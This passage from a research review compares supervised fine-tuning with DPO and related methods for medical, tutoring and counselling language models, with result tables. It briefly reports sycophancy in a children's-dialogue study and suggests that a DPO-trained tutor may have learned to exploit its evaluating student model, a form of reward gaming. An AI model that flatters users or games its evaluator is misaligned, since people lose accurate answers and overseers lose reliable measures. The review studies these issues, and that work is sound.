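Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, which are enough to recognise an infection from listed symptoms. They propose that DPO, by contrasting good answers with bad ones, can teach more complex patterns and so something closer to comprehension, but their results have simpler explanations.

SFT had already reached 0.97 or 0.98 on the classification task, so DPO had almost no room to improve the score. This result therefore doesn't show that simple tasks need only SFT. If task complexity determined whether DPO helps, both models should have improved on urgency triage, which relies on abstract criteria. Mistral's score fell slightly instead.

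Like Feng and Yang's question-matching task, each triage task has only two labels, so the rejected reply adds no information and DPO rewards almost the same thing as more SFT. DPO's large gain in provider triage therefore probably came from longer training, better settings or the different weighting of examples. SFT on 1,300 labelled messages had raised Llama3's score by only 0.03, which suggests the SFT run was poor. The team also tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, so it could choose from more settings for DPO than for SFT.

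A run with equal extra SFT would have helped to settle this, but the team didn't include one. They did set the length of each run by finding where its validation error levelled off, so more SFT on the same answers might have added little. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some support for that view. The researchers tuned SFT and DPO separately on medical image-and-text models, again with the SFT answers as the chosen replies. Further passes of SFT barely changed the scores, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 for one model, and the researchers concluded that extra training alone did not explain DPO's gains.

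For the exam questions, SFT trained the model only on the right answer, while the rejected replies in DPO added new information in the form of wrong options that examiners had written to look plausible. The improvement fits Hamdan and Yuret's finding that plausible wrong answers are especially useful in training. However, a model can learn to avoid such answers without understanding medicine any better.

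*MedLLM* (2026) reports that, in a medical model with 100 million parameters, DPO greatly widened the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy little. The researchers concluded that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added no new knowledge. The model was about 80 times smaller than Llama3 8B, so larger models may well behave differently.

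Developers can also produce plausible wrong answers without experts. In *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024) trained models to find answers to questions in radiology reports. They trained a model on half the data, had it answer every question, and used its mistakes as rejected replies. They also made wrong answers by rule, for instance by cutting a correct answer short or using the answer to another question. DPO raised the SFT model's F1 score by 1 to 3 points out of 100. Switching to a different type of language model had already added more than 10 points over earlier work.

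### Classifying mental-health interviews

A preference stage can also do harm. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) compared SFT with three preference methods on 189 interviews in which a hidden human operated a virtual interviewer called Ellie. The model had to assign each text to one of four classes based on anxiety and depression. Arcan derived the labels from the framework of a short screening questionnaire, not from clinicians' diagnoses. A program scored the model's answers, with no physician or LLM judge.

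The four-class scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class, giving rare and common classes equal weight. Arcan ran each preference method on the original data and again after adjusting the class balance. Every figure comes from the best run, and the last two columns show each preference method's result on whichever version of the data gave the better score.

| Method | Four classes, original data | Four classes, rebalanced | Anxiety (yes or no) | Depression (yes or no) |
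|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.340 | not tested | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| DPO | 0.247 | 0.349 | 0.598 | 0.593 |
| ORPO | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.644 | 0.670 |
| KTO | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.281 |

On the original data, SFT beat all three preference methods. The gap between ORPO and KTO was wider than SFT's lead over either ORPO or DPO, and Arcan concludes that the choice of method mattered more than adding a preference stage.

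ORPO on rebalanced data had the highest four-class score, but Arcan didn't try SFT on rebalanced data, so the advantage of 0.04 may come from the rebalancing. SFT scores higher when classes are weighted by their frequency (0.645, compared with 0.597 for ORPO). ORPO also trains mostly by imitation, as SFT does. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, scored 0.352 on the four classes and beat every other method in the table on anxiety and depression.

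KTO's scores match those of a model that gives every text the same label. Such a model correctly labels every text in one class and none in the other three, so its average recall is exactly 0.25, which is what Arcan reports for KTO. The label appears to be "neither anxious nor depressed", because KTO's accuracy on each yes-or-no question is close to the share of people without that condition. A screening tool that always gave this label would miss everyone with anxiety or depression.

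These results don't directly contradict the gains Savage's group found in triage. Arcan describes preference training as following SFT, but doesn't specify which checkpoint the preference runs started from. If those runs started from a model without SFT on this task, DPO's low score could be another case of the cold-start problem.

### Writing notes from consultations

Turning a conversation into a clinical note is closer to everyday hospital work. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write outpatient notes from dialogue between doctor and patient. They ran SFT on half of about 1,360 dialogues and DPO on the other half. For DPO, Google's Gemini Pro wrote the preferred notes, and the model being trained wrote a new set of rejected notes for each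 of three rounds.

They scored the notes with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a note shares with Gemini's version. For the chat version of Llama 2, the score on the "Assessment and Plan" section fell from 0.454 before training to 0.330 after SFT, then rose to 0.489 after DPO. The score on the "Subjective" section, which records the patient's own account, went from 0.359 to 0.287 to 0.478. Part of DPO's gain made up for the drop caused by SFT, so comparing only the SFT and DPO scores would overestimate the value of the whole recipe.

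Wang and colleagues found that notes were too wordy after SFT and that DPO brought them closer to the required format, so much of the rise in ROUGE-1 may reflect length and layout. The model being trained also wrote the rejected notes, and Pan and colleagues showed that in this case DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen replies. More SFT on Gemini's notes might therefore have produced a similar improvement, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

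Two further rounds of DPO then used physicians' preferences. Three physicians picked the best and worst of three notes for each prompt and corrected small errors in the best one. After the first round, two of the physicians noticed that the notes were better and had fewer invented details. This is direct clinical feedback on a preference stage, but only an informal impression.

In the more careful blinded evaluation, three other physicians rated notes on 40 consultations without knowing whether a physician, Gemini or the trained model had written them. In 90.4% of evaluations of the trained model's notes, they rated them at least "acceptable" for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. Gemini scored highest on all three. The evaluation included only the final model, so it supports using that model but does not show that DPO improved on SFT.

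### Conversations with patients

In *IIMedGPT*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied both stages to Chinese medical dialogue. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model by SFT on about 220,000 instructions and answers from hospital records, together with medical conversations and general data. Medical postgraduates and doctors then labelled 15,000 preference examples, prioritising safety, then professionalism (which includes asking the patient for missing details), then fluency.

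Doctors also judged the safety of the finished model's replies, while GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency. Zhang and colleagues report that DPO improved the model on all three criteria, by varying amounts. The safety result is stronger evidence because doctors judged it. The model also beat several other Chinese medical models, but they had different starting points and training data, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of DPO.

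DPO on doctors' labels didn't make the model reliable about drugs. In one example the researchers give, the model replies to a diabetic patient whose blood pressure is 160/90. The Chinese reply recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two common classes of blood-pressure drug, and gives eplerenone as an example, though it belongs to neither class. The published English translation replaces eplerenone with enalapril, which is an ACE inhibitor.

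Developers of Chinese medical models still use this sequence. *DongYuan* (2026) describes a model for digestive disorders that combines Chinese and Western medicine, trained with three passes of SFT over 4,000 examples and then two passes of DPO.

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, studied replies that should both inform and comfort patients. They had language models rewrite real questions and doctors' answers from a medical website. The models made about 60,000 answers more empathetic. In another 50,000 exchanges, they changed the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor's answer to respond to that emotion. Preference training used the rewritten reply as the chosen response and the doctor's original as the rejected one.

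They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model on the emotional exchanges with SFT, DPO or KTO. In some runs, they first used SFT on the 60,000 empathetic answers. An LLM judge specialised in emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring each reply was, and the table gives the average. BLEU-1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the rewritten reply.

| Training | Warmth (0 to 1) | BLEU-1 |
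|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 17.6 |
| None, but the prompt asks for an emotional response | 0.64 | 17.5 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 37.7 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 44.5 |
| First round of SFT only | 0.65 | 19.8 |
| First round, then more SFT | 0.63 | 44.6 |
| First round, then DPO | 0.65 | 26.7 |
| First round, then KTO | 0.63 | 44.1 |

DPO gave the warmest replies, but only by 0.03 over a prompt that required no training. After a first round of SFT, DPO left warmth unchanged, while more SFT lowered it slightly. DPO's replies also shared far fewer words with the target replies than replies from further SFT did. Tsai and Chen suggest that both replies in a pair already contain the medical content, so DPO does little to strengthen it. This fits the DPO loss, which rewards only the differences between the two replies.

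The sample replies show how this can go wrong. A patient with burning pain in the feet asks whether the nerves are dead or only damaged. The SFT model's reply suggests nerve damage and recommends a neurologist and an MRI scan of the spine. The DPO model's reply offers sympathy, an appointment and unspecified "potential treatments". Another patient fears HIV after a condom broke, and has tested negative several times over the past three months. The DPO model's reply comforts the patient at length, then prescribes antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, although doctors start such preventive treatment within 72 hours of exposure. The SFT model's reply is also confused, stating that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV.

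No doctor or patient judged any of these replies, and the LLM judges disagreed about the first round of SFT. The emotion judge scored DPO lower with that round than without it, while a general-purpose judge comparing replies preferred models that had it. Word overlap also can't detect a wrong prescription. The same limitation applies to *Empathy by Design* (2025), in which DPO for conversations with caregivers raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's similarity to reference replies from 0.793 to 0.834. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), which also ran DPO from an SFT checkpoint, warns that better algorithmic scores may not lead to better clinical decisions.

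### Removing one specific fault

Preference pairs seem to work best when they target a single, well-defined fault. For example, radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with an earlier one and write that the heart is "unchanged", so a model trained on their reports learns to make such comparisons even when it is given only one scan.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, built 19,806 preference pairs to stop models from inventing references to earlier scans. The rejected reply in each pair was the radiologist's original report, and the chosen reply was the same report after GPT-4 had removed such references, for example by changing "consolidation has worsened" to "consolidation is present". They took a model that had already learned to write reports and trained it further with either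 SFT on the edited reports or DPO on the pairs. Both ran for the same number of steps, so this experiment includes the control that Savage's lacked.

The researchers also tried two weighted versions of DPO. Most lines are identical in the preferred and rejected reports, but ordinary DPO still counts them in the rejected report's probability. One version gave these shared lines half weight, and the other ignored them.

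| Further training | Lines per report citing an earlier scan | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO | 0.42 | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 1.32 | 70% |

The line counts come from a keyword search. RadCliQ is an automatic accuracy measure designed to match radiologists' opinions. For the last column, a radiologist or a radiology trainee checked 33 cases without knowing which model had written each report. These readers also counted the lines that referred to earlier scans and found the same pattern, with 0.97 per report after SFT and 0.52 after ordinary DPO.

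DPO removed most of the invented comparisons, while SFT removed hardly any. SFT improved general accuracy, as measured automatically, much more than DPO did. The half-weight version had the fewest invented comparisons, but 28 of its 33 reports contained major errors, compared with 21 for the starting model. The sample is small, but a hospital would want to investigate the increase before using the model. The researchers didn't try SFT followed by DPO, which might have combined the two benefits.

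Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss is necessary because better data alone didn't remove the fault. This overstates their evidence, since GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references from the training reports. Judging by their counts of edited lines, very roughly 1.5 references per report remained, close to the 1.28 that the SFT model wrote. SFT may have reproduced the faults left in its examples, and thoroughly cleaned reports might have worked better. DPO could still learn from the difference between the original and edited reports, much as it learned from pairs of weak replies in Geng and colleagues' experiments. The finding is therefore most useful to builders who can't clean their data completely. A year later, the review *Decoding large language models for radiology* still used this work as its example of DPO.

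*TD-DPO* (2026) reports a similar advantage in dialogue between doctors and autistic children, where the aim was to reduce sycophancy, such as accepting a child's wrong answer. The researchers created the rejected replies by having a language model make the smallest possible edits that would turn a doctor's correct reply into an unacceptable one. Across three sets of scores, further SFT on the chosen replies raised the SFT model's result by 6 to 10 percentage points. TD-DPO, a variant of DPO that takes account of where the two replies differ, scored another 15 to 24 points higher.

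## Comparisons in tutoring dialogue

A tutor's reply can be correct and still teach badly, for instance by working out the answer for the pupil. A preference pair can mark such a reply as worse than a hint. *EduDial* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how much training on such pairs adds in mathematics lessons, and is the clearest comparison of the two stages in tutoring. It tested one model in four versions: without further training, with SFT only, with DPO only and with both.

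### Four versions of one mathematics teacher

The starting model was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. For SFT, OpenAI's o1 wrote 13,700 lessons, 100 for each of 137 chapters of school mathematics. In each lesson, which runs from an introduction to a summary, a teacher talks to an excellent, a medium and a struggling student and asks roughly 14 questions.

The 20,550 preference pairs have the narrower purpose of teaching the model to adapt to the student. For each pair, a language model wrote a message typical of one kind of student, such as a struggling student who expands $(a+b)^2$ as $2a+2b$. The SFT teacher's answer became the rejected reply. To get the chosen reply, the researchers gave a language model the same message and a strategy for that kind of student, such as encouragement and small steps for struggling students or harder follow-up questions for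 excellent ones.

Each version then taught one student at a time, on chapters outside the training data. GPT-4o scored the lessons from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The table shows the average score and the scores for four of the qualities, for lessons with struggling students. "Thinking" means prompting the student to reason, and "goal" means moving the lesson towards its objectives.

| Training | Average | Adaptability | Thinking | Goal | Fluency |
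|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.14 | 3.06 | 3.75 |
| DPO only | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.93 |
| SFT only | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.89 | 4.45 | 4.77 |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.48 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 4.83 | 4.77 |

DPO raised the average by 0.77 on its own but by only 0.24 after SFT. The gain after SFT was similar for excellent students (0.22) and medium ones (0.20).

Part of the difference is probably because SFT and DPO teach some of the same things. The chosen replies also come from a model playing a teacher who guides and asks questions, so DPO alone picks up some of what the lessons teach. But the scale stops at 5, which leaves less room for improvement after SFT. The untrained model scored 2.01 points below the maximum and the SFT model 0.76 points below it. DPO closed 38% of the gap for the untrained model and 32% for the SFT model, so by that measure it was almost as effective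 after SFT as before.

After SFT, DPO raised the score for adaptability most (by 0.45), followed by goal (0.38) and thinking (0.36). Fluency didn't change; it was already high, and both replies in a typical preference pair are probably fluent. DPO alone raised thinking almost exactly as much as SFT alone did, while leaving fluency 0.84 lower. In a separate test with three students at once, adding DPO raised thinking by 0.67 but lowered fluency by 0.36.

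### Swapping the chosen and rejected replies

Wei and colleagues also ran DPO with the labels reversed, so the model learned to favour the replies that ignored the strategy. The text and the amount of training stayed the same. In classes of three, the SFT model averaged 4.23. DPO with the correct labels raised this to 4.47, while DPO with the reversed labels lowered it to 4.18, which suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

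The reversed-label test doesn't rule out plain imitation, though. The SFT model wrote the rejected replies, so reversing the labels made its own replies the chosen ones, and it had little to learn from those. Pan and colleagues' results for such pairs suggest that more SFT on the 20,550 replies chosen under the correct labels might have produced much of the same improvement, but Wei's group didn't try it.

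The published scores for this test also look unusually uniform. The team repeated it on a model that had already learned from another set of tutoring dialogues. Training that model on the reversed pairs raised its ratings on all nine qualities by 0.06 or 0.07, and training it on the correct pairs raised them by 0.31 or 0.32. Ratings of nine different qualities would normally vary more than that, as they did in the comparison of the four versions, so the reversed-pairs result deserves less weight.

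The main comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers chose their training settings by grid search on the test set, which probably inflated the final scores. The students were language models that had learned their roles from the same synthetic lessons as the teacher, so the SFT teacher met students who behaved much like those in its examples. It wouldn't have this advantage with real pupils. GPT-4o had also helped to check the training data before it scored the lessons, which adds a risk of judge bias.

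Five mathematics teachers scored lessons too, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-4o's. They gave the starting model 2.53 and the finished one 4.36 in classes of three, but they didn't score the versions trained with only one stage. The finished model was worse at mathematics than the starting model. Its score fell from 91.1% to 87.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 43.3% to 33.3% on the harder AIME 2024, a difference of three problems out of 30. Without a score for the SFT-only model, we can't tell which stage caused the drop.

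### Imitating human tutors and imitating GPT-4o

EduDial used one source of examples for SFT, but Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) tried two in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* and found that the choice made a large difference. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instruct model on MathDial, a collection of dialogues about school word problems in which crowd workers played the tutor and GPT-3.5 played the student.

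The researchers trained one version of the model to imitate the human tutors and another to imitate turns that GPT-4o had written for the same dialogues. They then trained the second version further with DPO. GPT-4o scored every model's turns from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering accuracy, progress and guidance. A separate student model estimated how likely the student was to answer the next question correctly.

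| Tutor | Rubric score | Turns with a useful hint | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 6.97 | 49% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 9.40 | 96% | 0.49 |
| Llama, no further training | 7.20 | 64% | 0.43 |
| Llama, SFT on human tutors | 4.73 | 21% | 0.47 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o | 8.93 | 91% | 0.47 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o, then DPO | 9.37 | 96% | 0.65 |

SFT on human tutors' turns lowered the model's rubric score from 7.20 to 4.73, well below the tutors' own score. Many of the tutors' turns are short and only ask the student to try again. In the tests, the model always output its most likely next token, which probably made it repeat these stock phrases and omit the rarer, more specific hints.

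SFT on GPT-4o's turns raised the score to 8.93 instead. The gap between the two SFT models is 4.2 points, nearly ten times the 0.44 that DPO added afterwards. GPT-4o's bias towards its own style may explain some of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, since the share of turns with a useful hint differed by 70 percentage points. Developers with transcripts of ordinary tutoring should therefore check their quality before using them for SFT. The Llama model without fine-tuning, given the rubric in its prompt, scored higher than the model trained on the human transcripts.

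### Pairs that reward a predicted outcome

Many preference pairs record only that one reply came from a better model. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, for instance, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained tutors for ten African languages on pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen replies and much smaller models wrote the rejected ones. They report gains of 1.8% to 15.5% from combining SFT and DPO, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Such pairs don't show what a learner does after reading the reply.

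Scarlatos and colleagues built that information into their pairs. For each point in a dialogue they collected four candidate turns, from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two Llama models. The student model read the dialogue with each candidate added and gave a probability $y$ that the student would answer correctly. GPT-4o gave the candidate a rubric score, which the researchers rescaled to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The combined score was

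$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the main experiment. Any two candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.1 formed a preference pair. This gave 9,662 pairs for training.

In one test dialogue, a student has to find the profit on strawberries that cost 50 dollars a dozen and sell for 30 dollars per half-dozen. The student has mistaken the 60 dollars of sales for profit. The human tutor mentions the cost and asks the student to try again, which scores $y = 0.33$ and 4 on the rubric. GPT-4o works out the cost and profit for half a dozen and then asks for the total, which scores $y = 0.59$ and 10 on the rubric. The combined scores are about 0.35 for the human tutor's turn and 0.80 for GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's turn would have been the chosen reply in training. The DPO model's turn asks only what 50 divided by 2 is, and scores $y = 0.84$ and 10 on the rubric.

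As this case suggests, the model raised the predicted chance of success mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. Most of these tasks were harder than halving 50. Smaller steps can help a student who is stuck, but a tutor could also make the next answer more likely to be correct by asking questions that teach nothing. The rubric half of the score gives some protection against this.

The researchers trained models with five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and tested them on 500 turns. A higher value generally raised the predicted chance of a correct answer and lowered the rubric score, but this trade-off disappeared at the extremes. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1 did not improve the predicted chance further, and reducing it from 0.25 to 0 lowered the rubric score instead of raising it. Values between 0.5 and 0.75 kept most of the gains in both measures.

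DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct student answer from 0.47 to 0.65, but the student model that made this prediction had also chosen the preference pairs used for training. Given one tutor turn that led to a correct answer and one that led to a wrong answer, the student model rates the successful turn higher 76% of the time, so DPO may have trained the tutor to exploit some of the student model's mistakes. That accuracy was measured on dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the students, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict a child's answers. Only trials with real pupils can show whether they learn more from the tutor trained with DPO.

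Even so, the result shows that preference pairs can teach a model a goal that is missing from the examples. GPT-4o reached only 0.49 when prompted to aim for correct answers, so a model that imitated it was unlikely to reach 0.65. The study did not test SFT on the highest-scoring of the four candidates at each point, which would have been a tougher comparison because the best of four should beat the average GPT-4o turn.

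Two university students also rated 50 turns from the human tutors, GPT-4o and the DPO model, without knowing which was which. On average they placed the DPO model first on both the rubric and the student's likely success. But they barely agreed with each other (the rank correlation on likely success was 0.06), and they saw no turns from the SFT models.

### Reinforcement learning on whole lessons

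*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards whole dialogues between a tutor and a simulated student, a broader target than a single turn. The simulated student has an explicit record of the skills it has mastered, and a reward model scores each finished dialogue on eight criteria, including accuracy, emotional support and whether the tutor avoided giving the answer away.

The team started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used SFT on dialogues with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the tutor. This raised the average score only from 79.6 to 81.5 out of 100. The model gave answers away less often, but its accuracy score dropped from 87.9 to 83.5. SFT again depended on the quality of its examples. When an older simulator played the student in the dialogues, the average was 79.4, no better than before training.

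Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 92.9 and accuracy to 94.0. The first version gained partly by lengthening dialogues from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, probably because a longer dialogue gives the tutor more chances to meet the criteria. A penalty for extra rounds brought the length back to 6.9 without lowering the average.

All these scores came from the reward model used for training. With an independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the finished tutor scored 84.2 and the starting model 69.1. Experienced teachers preferred the finished tutor in 64% of blind comparisons and the starting model in 31%. The gain also held with two other student simulators. These checks support the recipe as a whole, but none included the SFT-only model, so they don't confirm how much of the gain came from the second stage.

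An English-tutoring model shows a similar pattern, with hardly any gain from the first stage. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, began with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 0.629 on 78 test dialogues. SFT on real teachers' turns raised the score to 0.663, a gain well within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.832. Over training as a whole, the share of replies that gave away too much fell from 35% to 3%.

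That SFT stage used only about 150 examples at a very low learning rate, so the comparison is weak evidence of what SFT could have achieved. It does suggest that a model that can already hold a conversation may need very little SFT before reinforcement learning. As in the other tutoring studies, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the evaluation.

### Training the simulated students

Because so much of this evidence depends on simulated students, some researchers have trained models to imitate real ones. These models have to make the mistakes a particular child would make, and preference optimisation has added much less to them than to tutoring models.

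Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils on the learning platform Eedi. They trained a model on the pupils' turns with SFT, then sampled several replies from it for each turn and scored them for similarity to what the pupil wrote. Finally, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies.

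Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, added each pupil's history. One model condensed the pupil's earlier answers and chats into a short profile, and another used the profile to predict the pupil's next turn. For DPO, the chosen reply was the pupil's real turn, and the rejected reply was the SFT model's output when given the profile of a pupil with different skills. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write profiles that made the real turns easier to predict.

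The table shows the percentage of simulated turns that matched the real one after SFT and after DPO. "Same move" means the same kind of turn, such as an answer or a request for help. The last column counts only cases where the real pupil made a mistake.

| Simulated student | Same move | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlatos and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 66.5 → 67.6 | 55.6 → 57.5 | 8.2 → 5.8 |
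| Scarlatos and colleagues, 8 billion | 66.7 → 68.4 | 56.7 → 57.6 | 6.6 → 5.3 |
| Duan and colleagues, 8 billion, no history | 58.6 → 59.3 | 46.5 → 47.4 | 10.2 → 10.8 |
| Duan and colleagues, with profiles | 58.9 → 59.3 | 43.6 → 45.7 | 11.5 → 14.3 |
| Duan and colleagues, with improved profiles | 60.2 → 60.5 | 46.1 → 46.6 | 14.2 → 15.0 |

Without a history, DPO changed little. In Duan's version of that comparison, every difference was smaller than the variation between the five data splits. In the earlier study, DPO made the models less likely to reproduce a pupil's mistake. For the larger model, the published rates correspond to about 60 matches after SFT and 48 after DPO, among some 900 mistakes. Chance could explain that drop, although the smaller model's drop was larger. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that the preference pairs caused the problem. The SFT model seldom reproduced the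 pupil's mistake, so few of its sampled replies could serve as good examples of it.

With profiles, DPO raised the rate of matching mistakes from 11.5% to 14.3%. After reinforcement learning improved the profiles, DPO added only 0.8 points, so the gains from the two kinds of training overlapped, much as those from SFT and DPO did in EduDial. The results with profiles come from a single data split, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

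Duan and colleagues think that preference training achieved little in the earlier work because the model knew nothing about the individual pupil. This is plausible because no training method can teach a model to predict a mistake from a prompt that contains no clue to it. But besides adding pupil profiles, they also changed the preference pairs, using the pupil's real turn as the chosen reply instead of a sample from the model. A run with the old pairs and the new profiles would show which change mattered.

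## Comparisons in counselling and emotional-support dialogue

Good advice can be unhelpful if it comes too early. A student who has just done badly in an exam may want someone to acknowledge the disappointment before suggesting a revision plan. In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built training data to address this problem and scored four models before training, after SFT and after DPO.

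### Repairing one fault at a time

The StageWell data consists of Chinese dialogues that support teenagers with everyday distress. Each conversation follows six steps: building trust, clarifying the problem, finding strengths, imagining a better future, planning a small action and summing up. For SFT, language models rewrote existing mental-health dialogues to follow these steps, producing 12,445 conversations with about eight replies each.

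To build 1,849 preference pairs for DPO, the researchers collected replies from SFT-trained models and used an LLM judge to find faulty ones, which became the rejected replies. A language model then rewrote each one to repair one named fault, keeping the same conversation, step and approximate length. In one pair, a student who studied all week and still did badly doesn't want to talk to anyone. The rejected reply tells the student to list the mistakes and reset the study plan, while the chosen reply acknowledges the effort and the disappointment.

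The test set contained 120 other dialogues, revised by 28 people with a background in education or psychology. An LLM judge rated quality from 1 to 5 and flagged critical faults, such as unsafe advice, invented facts or overstepping the supporter's role. Each cell shows the results before training, after SFT and after DPO.

| Model | Quality | DPO's share of the gain | Dialogues with a critical fault |
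|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3.56 → 3.97 → 4.23 | 39% | 7 → 6 → 4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 3.30 → 3.79 → 3.94 | 23% | 4 → 4 → 5 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 2.38 → 3.77 → 3.92 | 10% | 17 → 5 → 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.44 → 3.75 → 3.88 | 5% | 69 → 4 → 4 |
| Average quality, total faults | 2.670 → 3.821 → 3.993 | 13% | 97 → 19 → 17 |

Quality rose by 1.32 points and the rate of critical faults fell by 0.167 between the untrained models and the DPO models. These headline figures combine the effects of SFT and DPO. On average, SFT supplied 87% of the gain in quality and DPO 13%.

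The 87% also depends heavily on Gemma, which did so badly before training that almost any suitable examples would have helped. Without Gemma, DPO's share rises to about 20%. DPO added 0.13 to 0.26 points to each model, so its share varied mainly because some models started out weaker and gained more from SFT.

The rate of critical faults fell from 0.202 to 0.040 with SFT and to 0.035 with DPO. DPO's reduction is a net change of two dialogues in 480, and GLM-4 had one more faulty dialogue after DPO than before. These differences are too small to show that DPO improved or worsened safety.

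Part of DPO's gain in quality may come from how the models were scored. Wang and colleagues used the same protocol to find faulty replies, define the repairs and score the finished models, so DPO trained the models towards the standards they were tested on. They also kept no validation set for DPO and chose the DPO checkpoint partly by an evaluation score. A preference for long replies is a less likely explanation, because the chosen replies were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (44 characters against 46).

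However, the DPO stage was very gentle, with one pass through the pairs, a learning rate a hundred times lower than in SFT and a high $\beta$ of 0.7. A stronger second stage might have added more.

It isn't clear that repairing a single fault caused the improvement. In 56% of the pairs, the rejected reply scored poorly on three qualities, so the chosen reply could still have two of those faults. Repairs most often targeted relevance to what the user had said, which also improved most after DPO (by 0.22). Acknowledging feelings was the second most common target but improved least (by 0.09), perhaps because it already had the highest score after SFT. The study includes no version trained on complete rewrites or given further SFT on the repaired replies.

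### Acceptance and Commitment Therapy

In *The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025), SFT made the model worse. The study concerns Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT), a form of cognitive behavioural therapy that aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts rather than remove the thoughts. Mistral-Large wrote both sides of 100 therapy sessions, and another language model checked each turn and sent weak ones back for revision. Tahir then rated the transcripts and kept the best 50, which contain 1,250 therapist replies.

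Tahir trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model on this material with either SFT or ORPO, which combines imitation and preference in one loss. With each method, Tahir trained one version that wrote out its reasoning before replying and one that didn't. Each version then completed 150 sessions of 25 turns with patients simulated by GPT-5 mini. Mistral-Large, fine-tuned on human ratings, scored each session for fidelity to ACT and for empathy.

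| Training | Fidelity, no reasoning | Fidelity, with reasoning | Empathy, no reasoning | Empathy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 26.26 | 26.87 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| SFT | 22.12 | 24.79 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.48 | 29.56 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

The drop after SFT is probably real. Mistral-Large generated the training transcripts and a version of it scored the sessions, so any bias towards its own style should have raised the SFT models' scores. The empathy scores add little independent support, because they came from the same judge and closely follow the fidelity scores.

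Tahir started ORPO from the instruct model rather than the SFT model, so the study compares imitation alone with imitation plus a preference term. It doesn't test preference training as a second stage, so it can't show whether that would have fixed the SFT model's problems.

The paper also doesn't explain where the rejected replies came from. They may be the replies that the checking model sent back, since each of those has an approved version for the same point in the conversation. The 50 discarded transcripts are a less likely source, because they involve other patients and so don't offer a second reply to the same message.

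This gap matters for Tahir's interpretation, which is that a model trained with SFT copies the *content* of a therapist's replies, while one trained with ORPO learns the *process*, such as pacing, stance and reflective listening. ORPO would then have the advantage because ACT depends on process. But neither loss separates process from content, and what the model learned from ORPO's preference term depends on how the rejected replies differed from the chosen ones. It could have learned a better stance if the rejected replies were fluent but lectured the patient, but if they were incoherent, it would have learned mainly to avoid incoherence.

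The StageWell results show that imitation can teach at least one kind of process. SFT raised the share of replies that matched the expected step of the conversation from 42% to 65%, and DPO raised it only to 66%. Following six steps in order is a cruder skill than adopting the stance of an ACT therapist, but it still requires the model to learn when to take each step.

Tahir's own results support the same conclusion. Adding written reasoning to the SFT examples raised fidelity by 2.7 points, perhaps because it explained why the therapist replied as they did. This suggests that a model can learn process by imitation if the examples make the process explicit.

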